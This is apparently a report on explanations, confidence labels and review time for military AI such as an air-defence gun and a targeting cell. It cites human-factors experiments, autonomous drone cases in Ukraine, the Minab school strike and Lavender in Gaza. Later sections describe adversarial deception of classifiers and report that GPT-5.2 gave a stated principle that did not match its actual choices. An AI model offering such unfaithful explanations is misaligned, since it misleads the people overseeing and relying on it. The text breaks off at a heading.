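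One possible reason is that even advice with the lower label, 60%, was more likely right than wrong. A student who couldn't find an error had no good reason to reject it, so the label could help only by prompting a better search. Tatasciore and colleagues contrast this with a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter on pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. In that experiment, low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, and pilots who saw the system's changing confidence were less prone to automation bias than those who saw only its overall reliability. A common strategy was to do the opposite of low-confidence advice, which works when only 25% of it is right but means rejecting the correct advice too.

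Labels may also help more when people are busy. In some earlier studies where participants had to do a second task at the same time, graded alarms worked better than on-off ones. This could apply to the gun's crew, which also has to follow the radio. However, the students' labels were accurate. In fog, a label that still reads "highly confident" would encourage the crew to accept advice when it should be checking it.

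A confidence label is worth showing to the crew mainly if it changes what somebody does. For example, the gun could hold fire when the confidence score is below a set threshold, unless the crew approves the shot. The cell can use the labels to decide which buildings to check first, though it should still check some of the high-scoring ones.

Gegoff and colleagues (2023) varied the reliability of an aid's advice, and participants knew how reliable it was before each block of decisions. According to Tatasciore and colleagues' summary of the results, a fuller display made people less likely to reject correct advice from the less reliable aid and better at catching its mistakes, but did not help them catch the more reliable aid's mistakes. Gegoff and colleagues thought that participants may not have examined the display closely enough when they expected the advice to be right. Explanations may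 therefore help operators least in catching the rare errors of a very accurate weapon.

The US Army has also tested displays that include uncertainty. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) had 45 students monitor a simulated ground vehicle that accompanied soldiers. One group saw the vehicle's current status, a second also saw its reasoning, and a third saw both plus projections and uncertainty. The groups did not differ significantly in workload or in how well they answered questions about the situation. Only the second group's trust rose significantly over the session.

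With an average of 15 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also can't isolate the effect of uncertainty information, because the third group received it together with projections. Tatasciore and colleagues also describe two later experiments with uncrewed vehicles that have the same problem. People accepted correct advice more often when the display said, for example, that it was uncertain how fog would affect a vehicle's speed, but that display was also fuller in other ways. Unlike a bare score, such statements give a reason for the doubt, which a person may be able to act on.

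### A display for an ambiguous ship

*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), by the military sensor maker HENSOLDT and the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, shows what a more detailed warning might look like. In its scenario, a submarine officer watches the surface through a periscope camera while software detects and classifies ships.

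The screen has a panoramic view at the top, an enlarged view in the middle and a panel for more information on the right. The software labels two of three vessels as civilian but can't classify the third, so it draws a red box around it and opens a warning. The warning shows the scores for both labels and the harm a mistake could cause, either to the submarine or to civilians. The officer has to press a button to continue, and the software logs this.

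Next the officer sees two copies of the image, with coloured patches marking the parts that made the ship look military on one and civilian on the other. The side panel shows the ship's distance, course and speed. It also shows that the software predicts an attack if the ship is military and a risk of collision if it is a fishing boat. The officer zooms in on the "military" patch, recognises a whaling harpoon and orders the submarine to dive out of the boat's way.

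This is a good design for someone with a few minutes. It shows the officer where to look and lets the officer identify the object, which is probably better than a written argument for either label. The company and the institute also describe a camera system for guarding a camp. Its software detects people with confidence but can't tell whether they are playing, running or digging. It reports that they are too far away, and the officer points a zoom camera at them. In both cases, the display separates what the software has established from what is still uncertain, and the operator can find out more.

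In the periscope example, the classifier gave 28% to "training ship", which HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB treat as more or less civilian, although navies own many training ships. It gave 20% to "patrol boat", a military type, and the remaining 52% to other types. If more than 30 of those 52 points went to military types, the ship would be more likely military than civilian by the classifier's figures, even though a civilian type ranked first. A display that asks the officer to choose between "military" and "civilian" should add up the probabilities of all the types in each category.

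The warning appears only when the scores are low. The scenario's designers think the classifier had probably never been trained on whaling boats, and they take its low scores as a sign that it can report its own uncertainty. But classifiers can also give high scores to unfamiliar objects. If this one had given "patrol boat" 90%, no warning would have appeared and the officer might never have looked for the harpoon. The demonstration uses a single image chosen for the purpose, so it doesn't show how often the method would work.

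### Missing or old data

When a data source drops out, software may leave it out of the calculation, substitute a typical value or carry on with the last one it received. The output can look as complete as before, and the explanation can stay the same while its meaning changes. "No friendly identification signal" might mean that the gun's receiver queried the object and got no reply. It might also mean that the receiver is off, in which case the message contains no information about the object. A requirement should make the system display a different message in each case.

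The crew needs to know which source is missing and whether the gun can still distinguish a helicopter from a drone without it. The cell can ask for more detail, such as when the source dropped out, whether anyone can restore it by the evening and how much the score depended on it.

The age of information is harder to judge, because its importance depends on how fast things change. The commander's order for the gun included a rule to hold fire within 2 km of any helicopter that has reported its position. A helicopter flying at 70 metres per second covers 2 km in about 29 seconds. If the pilot last reported a minute ago, the helicopter could be 4.2 km from its marked position, and holding fire around that position may not protect it. The map should therefore show a circle that grows with the time since the report, and the gun should apply the rule to the whole circle. A time stamp beside the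 helicopter would give the same information, but the gunner would have to calculate the distance.

For the cell, an analyst should decide how long each kind of claim stays valid, because the software can't always tell.

### Sources that disagree

Software often merges several sources into a single score. If one source strongly suggests a drone and another strongly suggests a helicopter, the score may be close to 50%, the same as when both sources are too blurred to suggest either. If the software gives one source more weight, the score may be high despite the disagreement. An explanation that lists only the evidence for the winning label will then hide the disagreement, which the operator most needs to see. The display should name the conflicting sources and show what each one indicates and how old it is.

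In their master's thesis *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Andersson and Othman (2026) studied how people react to such a conflict. Their 33 participants watched videos of an uncrewed ground vehicle carrying supplies, with a drone flying about ten seconds ahead of it. The vehicle stopped at a narrow passage and asked whether to continue by itself or hand over control. In the analysed trials, the vehicle's own camera always showed a clear path. The drone's earlier picture showed either the same clear path or an obstacle, which was a truck or fallen logs.

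Participants took over in 31.8% of the trials with conflicting pictures and 7.6% of those without. They did not take significantly longer to decide when the pictures conflicted, and they remained fairly confident in their decisions (6.0 out of 7, compared with 6.4 without a conflict). But their rating of the system's reliability fell from 6.4 to 2.9.

People may have started investigating the conflict before timing began, because in some of the videos the drone's earlier picture appeared several seconds before the vehicle asked for a decision. The timings therefore don't establish that people fail to investigate conflicts. The experiment also can't show whether conflicting pictures help people avoid real obstacles, since there were none in the analysed trials and every takeover was unnecessary. A needless takeover of a supply vehicle does little harm, whereas needlessly stopping the gun could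 let a real drone through.

The conflict in this experiment came partly from old data. Several participants were unsure when the drone had taken its picture, and one asked for the display to show the time difference, which Andersson and Othman recommend adding. A person who knows that the picture with the truck is older can consider that the truck has probably moved, rather than having to choose between two pictures without knowing which is newer.

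Participants rated the drone's information much less reliable than the vehicle's (3.2 against 5.7), yet only three would have preferred a system without it. Many liked having advance notice of possible trouble. It is reasonable to use a doubtful source for such warnings, provided nobody treats them as proof.

The crew has too little time to work out which sensor is wrong. The commander can decide in advance that the gun holds fire when the camera and radar readings conflict, and the screen can read "Holding fire: camera indicates drone, radar indicates helicopter." The cell can investigate a conflict between sources. If the informant saw grain five weeks ago and the call about ammunition came nine days ago, both may be right.

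### Deliberate deception

Fog affects the whole image, but an enemy who understands the classifier can change only the features it relies on. The image then stays sharp, and the classifier's score may stay high or even rise. The explanation can describe exactly what produced the output and still mislead. If the software nominates a barn as a target because of "covered trucks in the yard", that explanation may be accurate even though the enemy staged the scene. A test of whether the explanation is faithful to the software's process would not detect the deception.

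Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* lists camouflage and electronic warfare among the ways to distort what a system observes. It also warns that if a weapon keeps learning in the field, an enemy could influence how it adapts. The deception would then keep affecting the weapon's decisions after the decoy was gone.

Deception can also protect civilians. In the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, defenders have put plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition on Russian drones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, which cites The New York Times. Investigators had found unencrypted code in recovered drones that listed the types of object the drones were trained to attack. Anyone who captured the airfield's gun might find similar information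 in it, so detailed explanations of its classifier need to be protected as well as distributed.

A system can't reliably warn of a deception that it has failed to detect. Trials don't give a dependable error rate either, because the enemy can change methods afterwards. But the display can show how easily someone could fake each piece of evidence. Faking months of fuel deliveries, for example, takes much more effort than parking trucks in a yard. The cell should therefore look for a source that the enemy would have had to deceive separately, and should ask who would benefit from a strike on that building.

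The crew can't do this in eight seconds, so before the shift it needs to know which tricks the enemy has used recently and which signals it can still trust. If a drone may imitate a helicopter's approach, the crew shouldn't stop the gun because of the flight path alone. But pilots with broken transmitters depend on the crew recognising their flight path, so each warning about deception makes the crew a little more likely to shoot down a friendly aircraft.

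### When the link is lost

A weapon that loses the link to its operator may stop, return or continue, depending on its programming. If it continues, its software can still produce explanations, but nobody receives them. The operator has to know beforehand what the weapon will do without a link. Two sets of reports from Ukraine in 2026 illustrate this, though parts of both remain unconfirmed.

New Scientist published the first account in June. *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026), a Lithuanian article from Lrytas, relays it. The account comes from Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone manufacturer who supplied the technology. He said that about two years earlier, a military unit had programmed quadcopters to fly 3 to 5 km towards the front line near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. After about ten minutes they switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets and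 attacked them. The drones had no link and no video, and he said they would destroy whatever they found in the area.

According to Kokhanovskyy, piloted drones later found several dead soldiers and a truck, and the unit concluded that the autonomous drones had hit them. No recording shows the attacks. Kokhanovskyy was not present and did not name the unit, and Ukraine's defence ministry did not answer questions about the test. The Ukrainian news agency РБК-Україна's *Українські дрони отримали режим "Термінатор"*, citing Ars Technica, reports that there were ten drones and that Kokhanovskyy called the test a one-off. Tom's Hardware reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, later told The New York Times that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers autonomously as early as 2024. That supports the main claim but does not confirm the details. Homeland Security News Wire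 mentions the June report without saying how long ago the test took place, so readers may take it for a recent attack.

If the account is accurate, nobody could have explained any particular strike, then or later, because the people who launched the drones did not know what the drones had detected or passed over. Nobody could have cancelled the attack if soldiers had surrendered or an ambulance had driven into the area. The only useful explanation would have been one given to the unit before launch, covering what the model would treat as a target and who else might be in the area.

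The second case is a Russian strike in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 that killed three civilians. The New York Times reported it in August, and Tom's Hardware and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* relay its findings. Operators sent the drone towards a petrol station, and onboard software trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks chose the final aim point. The drone failed to clear an apartment building on the way, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

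Ukrainian officials and experts inferred that the drone was autonomous because its group of aircraft gave off no radio signals, and because investigators found computing modules, terrain images and targeting code in Russian drones that had no antennas for remote control. These are good reasons, but they come from one side in the war. Nvidia, which makes the modules, confirmed only that the photographs showed its product.

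The targeting code would not fully explain these deaths even if everyone accepted the evidence. It shows what the drone was looking for, but the people died because the drone hit a building on the way. Investigators therefore need a log that covers navigation and the state of the aircraft as well as the choice of target. The log also has to survive the explosion or be transmitted before the link fails, which may not be possible with a cheap one-way drone.

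РБК-Україна reports that Ukraine officially bars AI from the final stage of an attack and requires a person to give the command to strike. It also cites a Ukrainian officer who said that current drones can lock on to a target and follow it over the last metres. With such drones, the operator needs the explanation before giving the command, because there may be no chance to correct a mistake afterwards.

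The gun at the airfield is a harder case, because it might have to defend people after its cable breaks. If it always stopped when it lost contact, an enemy would have a good reason to cut the cable, but if it always continued, nobody could protect a helicopter that strayed into its field of fire. The commander could let it keep firing for ten minutes in the sector without helicopter routes, and then stop. The crew's screen would read: "Link lost 02:14. Gun active in north-eastern sector until 02:24." The crew could no longer stop the gun, but they could warn the pilots by radio.

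## Adjusting the explanation to the amount of information

Even when information is accurate, an operator may have too little to check a recommendation or too much to read before the deadline. The number of recommendations also matters, because someone who can review one target carefully may not be able to do the same for hundreds.

### The convoy experiments

The US Army's two RoboLeader experiments tested how the amount of information changes the value of an explanation. Wright and colleagues had each participant guide a crewed vehicle, a ground robot and a drone through a simulated town. Over three missions of about half an hour each, RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes, 12 of them right and 6 wrong.

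Icons on a map marked possible hazards, and messages from a commander confirmed them or reported that they had cleared. Some of these messages meant the participant should overrule RoboLeader. Participants also had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer questions about the situation. They had 15 seconds to acknowledge each suggestion, but the simulation then paused until they decided, so they were under less pressure than the gun's crew.

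Each participant saw one of three kinds of message:

- the suggestion alone
- the suggestion and the reason for it
- the suggestion, the reason, and how long ago RoboLeader had received the information (for example, one, four or six hours)

Both maps showed hazards on the current route, but only the high-information map also showed those on the proposed route. Wright and colleagues analysed 60 people in each experiment, 20 for each kind of message. The percentages below are calculated from the published averages.

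| Map and message | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | Correct rejection | Right suggestions rejected (of 12) | Correct acceptance | Seconds to decide when RoboLeader was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low information, suggestion alone | 3.25 | 46% | 0.75 | 94% | 7.6 |
| Low information, with reason | 1.15 | 81% | 0.93 | 92% | 7.2 |
| Low information, with reason and time | 2.65 | 56% | 0.34 | 97% | 7.9 |
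| High information, suggestion alone | 1.00 | 83% | 3.75 | 69% | 11.1 |
| High information, with reason | 0.90 | 85% | 3.80 | 68% | 11.5 |
| High information, with reason and time | 1.50 | 75% | 3.10 | 74% | 12.3 |

When participants had little information, those who saw the reasons for a suggestion accepted about a third as many wrong suggestions as those who saw the suggestion alone. Wright and colleagues call accepting wrong suggestions complacency, which may be slightly harsh. They had told participants that the alternative route was at least as safe as the original, so a needless detour may have seemed harmless.

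Adding the time undid most of the benefit. Participants knew what the time meant but hadn't been told how to use it. Wright and colleagues think this ambiguity made participants defer to RoboLeader, and they also suggest that the extra detail overwhelmed them. The workload ratings don't support the second explanation, since the group that saw the time reported a slightly lower workload than the others.

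This result complicates the advice to show the age of every source, because a time stamp probably helps only if the reader knows what follows from it. The growing circle around a helicopter's last reported position shows the crew where the helicopter might be now. With a label such as "Received four hours ago", training or the display also has to explain how quickly that kind of information goes out of date.

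Participants' ratings would have been a poor guide to the best display. In the low-information experiment, the group that saw reasons without times made the best decisions but gave RoboLeader the lowest rating for trust and usability, 95 out of 140, compared with 104 and 107 from the other two groups.

With more information on the map, reasons made almost no difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. People could already find most of the bad suggestions by comparing the routes themselves. The group that saw times accepted the most wrong suggestions this time, although the difference could easily be due to chance. That group also spotted significantly fewer threats on the cameras than the other two, so its messages, which were the longest, may have drawn attention away from the surroundings.

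With the fuller map, participants rejected at least four times as many correct suggestions as in the low-information experiment. In her dissertation on this research, *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, Wright (2016) notes that more information about the surroundings led to more rejections regardless of what RoboLeader revealed about its reasoning. Participants therefore caught more bad advice partly because they rejected more advice overall. Among those who saw reasons without times, the average score fell from 15.9 correct decisions out of 18 to 13.3.

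### Comparing two separate experiments

Wright and colleagues randomly assigned participants to a kind of message within each experiment, but did not randomly assign them between the two experiments. Both experiments recruited through the same university, and the average age in each was about 21, but participants in the high-information experiment scored lower on a test of spatial visualisation (0.52 against 0.61) and on a questionnaire about the tendency to be complacent with automation (36.8 against 39.9). Differences like these could account for some of the change in decisions between the experiments.

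For the groups that saw reasons, the high-information experiment also put more hazards on the map and made RoboLeader's messages longer, because they covered each hazard and how much weight it carried. The comparison can't show which change made people slower or lowered their scores.

The groups that saw only suggestions give the cleanest comparison, because only the map changed for them. Their wrong acceptances fell from 3.25 to 1.00, which is good evidence that people catch more bad advice when they can check it themselves.

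Reasons may still be useful when people have plenty of information. Participants with the fuller map accepted only one wrong suggestion in six even without reasons, which left little room for improvement. Still, reasons prevented about 2.1 wrong acceptances per person in the low-information experiment and 0.1 in the high-information one. The difference of 2.0 is about three times its standard error, calculated from the published figures, so it is probably not due to chance.

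For the gun, this suggests that a designer should first give the crew information to check the classification against, such as the reported positions of friendly aircraft. A reason for the classification is most valuable when the crew has no such information, for example because the radio has failed.

### Understanding against workload

A shorter explanation takes less effort to read but may leave out something the reader needs. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, describe this trade-off with a formula from information theory. The best simplification is the one that maximises

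I(Y;Z) − β I(X;Z)

The symbols mean the following:

- X is the full detail, such as the identity of every nominated building
- Y is what the reader needs to work out
- Z is the simplified version, which sorts the detail into groups
- I(Y;Z) is how much Z reveals about Y, measured in bits, where one bit settles an evenly balanced yes-or-no question
- I(X;Z) is how much of the original detail Z retains, also in bits, and serves as the measure of complexity
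- β is a number that sets how heavily complexity counts against the explanation

Suppose six of the planning cell's twelve nominations need another check today. The table compares three invented displays, with β = 0.2.

| Display | I(Y;Z) | I(X;Z) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups: "check today" and "no further check" | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.80 |
| Two groups of six by district, each with three that need a check | 0 bits | 1 bit | −0.20 |
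| All twelve listed separately, each marked for checking or not | 1 bit | 3.58 bits | 0.28 |

The district display is as simple as the first one, but it doesn't help the analyst decide what to check. The full list does, though it takes more reading. A higher β would favour even simpler displays.

Sanneman and colleagues tested the idea online. In one task, every square of a five-by-five grid had a value, and participants saw a coloured map that merged the squares into one to eight regions. They then ranked features of the grid by importance, drew the path they thought would collect the most value, and rated their workload. Another task used values attached to colours. Each analysis included 45 people.

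Some maps grouped squares by their true values, while others grouped them by something less relevant, such as their column. Two equally complex maps could therefore differ in how well they showed the values. Sanneman and colleagues measured this as distortion, the average squared error someone would make in predicting a square's value from its region.

Participants understood less when distortion was higher. On the ranking questions, the correlations between understanding and distortion were −0.83 and −0.97 for the two kinds of grid, and −0.47 and −0.40 for the two kinds of colour task (−1 would mean that understanding always fell as distortion rose). Complexity and workload were less strongly correlated, at 0.53 for one grid and between 0.18 and 0.24 elsewhere. These lower correlations were significant only when Sanneman and colleagues combined the results within each task.

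The evidence that bad simplification harms understanding is therefore stronger than the evidence that extra detail creates more work. In the convoy experiments, too, giving reasons did not increase reported workload. Anyone who shortens an explanation should worry at least as much about what they group together as about its length.

Distortion had no significant link with the paths people drew in the colour task. One likely reason is that the explanation appeared separately from the drawing grid, so people had to translate one into the other. This supports marking a helicopter's possible position on the gun crew's map instead of describing it in a side panel.

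The experiments set no time limit and used simple puzzles with known answers, which the method needs to produce a good grouping. The planning cell doesn't know in advance which nominations are wrong. If a designer uses the software's labels instead of the correct ones, a grain store mislabelled as an ammunition store will be grouped with the real ammunition stores.

### The time available for each target

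If N targets arrive over a period T and n people share them equally, each target gets n × T ÷ N of one person's time. The following results are for 1,000 targets in 24 hours (86,400 seconds).

| Arrangement | Time per target |
|---|---|
| One reviewer, working through the targets in sequence without a break | 86 seconds |
| 20 reviewers, all working for 24 hours without a break | 29 minutes |
| 20 reviewers, each working an eight-hour shift | 9.6 minutes |
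| The same 20 reviewers, if two of them must examine every target | 4.8 minutes |

The planning cell had 50 minutes for each of its twelve buildings. At that rate, 1,000 buildings would take 833 hours of work, or 105 people on eight-hour shifts. Extra reviewers don't give more time to a commander who has to approve every strike personally. The commander still has 86 seconds per target, and can use them well only if the reviewers have reduced their findings to a few sentences.

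These figures assume that staff do all the work on the day. If they had prepared 900 of the targets in earlier months, a single reviewer would have about 14 minutes for each of the other 100. But that leaves no time to check whether any of the 900 buildings is now used differently than when staff last looked.

### What is known about Iran and Gaza

The 86-second figure appears in a commentary on the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, published in the American defence and strategy publication War on the Rocks. The commentary divides a day by 1,000 strikes, a 24-hour tempo it calls "widely cited". The result is an average that assumes decisions were made one after another, so it does not show how long anyone spent on a target. Many people may have worked in parallel, and planners may have prepared many of the targets before the war.

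The same commentary claims that the Maven Smart System, military software built by Palantir and running Anthropic's Claude model, helped generate and prioritise targets in the war. Official statements have been more general. *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Good Morning America, 2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth telling a Senate committee that the advantage of AI extends to "targeting cycles", but he was describing what AI offers the armed forces, not how they chose targets in Iran.

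The best-known disputed strike happened on 28 February, the first day of the war, when a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed at least 168 people, according to the UN and Iranian officials cited by Military Times. US military investigators said American forces had probably carried out the strike. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI, including Maven, had identified the school as a target. The Pentagon still had not released its findings when Military Times reported on the matter in September, so it would be wrong to cite Minab as a proven AI error.

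The school shows why targets prepared in advance need a fresh check. It stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images found that the building had been inside the compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. A planner who had spent ten hours on the site in 2012 could reasonably have recorded the building as part of the base. Nobody has shown publicly that planners relied on such an old record, but if they did, someone with only 86 seconds could still have read a warning that the boundary had moved.

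The best-known figure for review time in Gaza comes from an Israeli intelligence officer's testimony, which Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine in April 2024. The officer described typically spending about 20 seconds on each person marked by the Lavender system, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli army said that its analysts had to check independently that targets met the legal definitions. The officer's account doesn't establish an average for the whole army. If it is accurate, the review could catch a woman marked by mistake but would probably miss a male civilian.

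Abraham's article is part of the record of *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a congressional hearing that the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held on 16 September 2026. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, testified that AI had shortened decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she told the commission, according to Military Times. She wanted tests under realistic time pressure that also examine whether operators can interrupt a system.

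Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, warned that small changes in input can substantially alter a statistical AI system's output. He also said investigators may struggle to reconstruct how a complex system produced a recommendation. If he is right, the cell can't assume that two similar-looking nominations are equally reliable without checking.

Steven Feldstein, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, asked how much the Pentagon was checking the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. He also noted that AI can help verify intelligence and detect changes in imagery. A tool that compared new satellite pictures with old target records could be more useful to a hurried reviewer than a longer explanation of why the target was originally nominated.

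Outsiders have few ways to settle these questions. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes militaries around the world bringing AI into decisions about whom to target and how to weigh civilian harm. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch testified that information about such uses has often come from investigative journalists and whistleblowers. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual civilian casualty reports include whether AI was involved. That would help only if targeting staff recorded what the software recommended and how long each person spent reviewing it.

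### Remedies for overload

The people who run a targeting cell can themselves show summaries with detail on request, flag exceptions, group similar cases, or cap the rate of recommendations. These steps are simpler than the larger changes to oversight that researchers have proposed. The experiments above did not test these four steps on real targeting, so comparing them relies partly on reasoning.

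If a system offers a short summary with detail on request, a commander with 86 seconds can read the summary and an analyst with half an hour can open the sources behind it. The summary omits whatever its writer or the software rated as unimportant. For building seven, "ammunition store, 64%, three sources" leaves out that the informant visited five weeks ago. The experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues showed that readers often don't ask for more detail. A summary should therefore always include the strongest evidence against the recommendation.

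**Flagging exceptions.** Software can flag nominations with low scores, conflicting sources or old data so that reviewers can focus on them, but errors that look normal then go unreviewed. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong and the software flags 150, including 60 of the wrong ones. Twenty reviewers on eight-hour shifts could spend 64 minutes on each flagged nomination if they ignored the rest, but they would miss the 40 errors among the other 850.

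If the reviewers gave each unflagged nomination five minutes, they would still have about 36 minutes for each flagged one. This seems the better use of their time, especially because the rule of distinction applies to every building. The absence of a flag should never count as approval. The cell should also fully review a random sample of unflagged nominations to estimate how many errors the flags miss.

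**Grouping similar cases.** If 40 nominations depend on the same intercepted phone, grouping them lets an analyst investigate the phone once instead of reading 40 separate explanations. If the phone turns out to belong to someone else, all 40 nominations come into question together.

Grouping buildings hides the one that differs from the others. Software that grouped them by location might have put the school in Minab with the naval installation next door. Sanneman and colleagues found some evidence that grouping works better when values change gradually from one place to the next, but the boundary between a base and a school is abrupt. The cell can use one explanation for the evidence that the buildings have in common, but it should list what is different about each building and approve each one separately.

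Dividing the reviewers' total time by the time a proper review takes gives a cap on the number of buildings they can review per shift. Twenty people on eight-hour shifts have 9,600 minutes, enough for 192 buildings at 50 minutes each. Under this cap, everyone reviewing a building has time to read the whole explanation and check part of it.

If the software produces 1,000 nominations a day, the cap keeps 808 of them from reaching a reviewer that day. These have to wait or lapse, and whoever designs the queue decides which ones. War on the Rocks describes a similar danger as a "triage trap", in which software determines which options a commander sees. The commander should therefore know how the queue works and how many nominations are waiting. Nominations that have waited too long should expire so that reviewers don't receive them with old evidence. Some military opportunities will be lost,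 and commanders may press for shorter reviews to save them.

The cap is the safest of the four measures to start with because it protects the time the other three need. The planning cell can then use flags to order its work, and summaries and groups to reduce repeated reading.

A cap is harder to apply to the gun than to the nominations from the cell's software, because the crew can't control how many drones an enemy sends. The commander can still limit how many objects one crew has to supervise at once. If the crew can judge three in the time available and a fourth appears, a second crew could take it. If there is no second crew, the commander has to decide before the shift whether the gun may fire at the fourth object without anyone having time to stop it.

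## Choosing an explanation method and checking that it describes the system correctly

A requirement can specify who gets an explanation, when, and about what, without specifying how the software produces it. The method matters because some techniques can produce a clear, sensible explanation that has little to do with how the system reached its output.

### DARPA's programme

Maathuis traces explainable AI back about five decades in *On Explainable AI Solutions for Targeting in Cyber Military Operations* and attributes the renewed interest to deep learning, which performs well but can't produce explanations of its decisions in human terms. In 2016 DARPA set out a research programme to create AI models that people could understand, with a range of designs that balanced explainability against performance. Several teams built and evaluated models, while another worked on psychological theories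 of explanation.

### Six methods applied to one ship

The whaling ship from the periscope scenario is a good case for comparing methods because we know what the ship is. The classifier assigned 28% to "training ship" and 20% to "patrol boat". HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB supply the heatmaps for this ship and describe a set of rules for attacks and collisions. The other outputs below are invented.

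A rule trace lists the explicit rules that the software applied and the facts that triggered them. If the log is complete, the trace describes that part of the system exactly. But a rule that predicts an attack by a military vessel relies on the classifier's label, and the trace can't show whether that label is right.

Heatmaps colour the parts of an image that most affected a score. *Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways to make them. One works backwards through the network to measure how sensitive the score is to each part of the image. The other alters copies of the image and compares the outputs. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB used a method of the second kind called RISE, which hides random parts of many copies and colours the parts that were visible when the score was high. Their heatmaps highlighted the harpoon for the military label and the rigging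 for the civilian one. A buyer can use RISE without seeing inside the supplier's model. However, a heatmap usually shows where the classifier responded but not what it responded to. A highlighted patch on the bow could mean "gun", "harpoon" or "grey paint", and Ras and colleagues warn that people may read the same map differently.

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, also alters the input, but then fits a simple model to the results. *Underwater SONAR Image Classification and Analysis using LIME-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) applies it to sonar images. In its standard form, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

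L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here *f* is the classifier, L measures how badly *g* reproduces its scores, π gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and Ω penalises complexity. *Responsible AI for Earth Observation* (2024) describes how LIME usually hides connected patches of a photograph and highlights those that count towards a label.

Puscas notes that LIME has sometimes proved unreliable. One possible reason is that a simple model can miss the combined effect of features. Suppose the classifier gives "patrol boat" a probability of 20% when both the harpoon and the grey hull are visible, and 5% otherwise. If LIME gives equal weight to all four combinations of visible and hidden, a linear model attributes 7.5 percentage points to each feature. But hiding either one while the other is visible would lower the probability by 15 points.

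The hidden patches cause another problem, because a ship with a grey square on its bow looks unlike anything in the training data. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) compares versions of LIME that fill the hidden patches with realistic scenery. On 100 photographs, one version did better than ordinary LIME on most proxy measures of explanation quality, but another did only about as well.

Software can also explain a label by showing similar past examples. It converts the ship's image into a list of numbers, as the classifier does internally, and retrieves the stored images with the closest lists. The officer might notice that none of these images shows a harpoon. But the search always returns something, even when no ship of that type is stored, and it may pick images because the sea or the light is similar. The display should therefore show how close the matches are.

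A counterfactual is a small change to the input that would have produced a different output, such as removing the rigging from an image so that the label changes from "training ship" to "patrol boat". The software finds it by trying edits until the label changes. The smallest edit may be a scatter of pixels that nobody can see, so designers have to restrict the search to changes that could happen in reality. Several edits may each change the label, and showing only one can make the feature it alters look like the sole reason for the output.

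A language model can turn the image, scores and sensor readings into a written explanation. If a separate classifier labeled the ship, the language model may have no access to that classifier's workings, in which case it can only suggest reasons that would fit the label. It typically fails by giving a plausible reason that played no part in the result.

The times below assume that the classifier takes 0.01 seconds per image and processes one image at a time, and that the language model produces 100 tokens per second. Better hardware could shorten most of these times considerably.

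| Method | Input | What the officer sees | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule trace | Label, distance, course and speed | "Attack predicted: military vessel, closing, within 3 km" | Under 0.01 s |
| Heatmap | Image and classifier | A coloured patch over the bow | About 0.03 s working backwards; 40 s with 4,000 altered copies |
| LIME | Image divided into patches, and classifier | Bow and hull outlined, each marked "+7.5 points" | 10 s with 1,000 copies |
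| Similar examples | Image and a library of labelled images | Three patrol boats and a training ship | Under 1 s |
| Counterfactual | Image, classifier and a list of permitted edits | "Without the rigging, 'patrol boat' would rank first" | 2 s with 200 edits |
| Language-model text | Image, scores, sensor readings and an instruction | "Possible patrol boat: gun-like object on bow, steady course towards you" | 8 to 38 s if the model reasons first |

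The last row uses median reasoning lengths from *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which tested 12 language models on multiple-choice questions. The medians ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens. Generating even the shortest would use up the gun crew's eight seconds, leaving no time to read it.

### Why a wrong explanation can convince

People usually can't see what a classifier computed, so they judge an explanation by whether it makes sense to them. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB conclude from a heatmap that a harpoon gun raised the classifier's military score for a ship. This is plausible because a harpoon gun looks something like a deck gun. But they do not report hiding the harpoon and running the classifier again, so the score may have come from the shape of the bow behind it.

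The officer would have identified the whaler whether the harpoon or the bow caused the classifier's mistake, because the heatmap only had to make him or her look at the bow. The cause matters more to a tester, because adding pictures of harpoons to the training data won't correct the mistake if the bow caused it.

Language models can produce more elaborate false reasons. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a vehicle would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so anyone who had believed the stated principle would have predicted its choice wrongly.

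### Three checks

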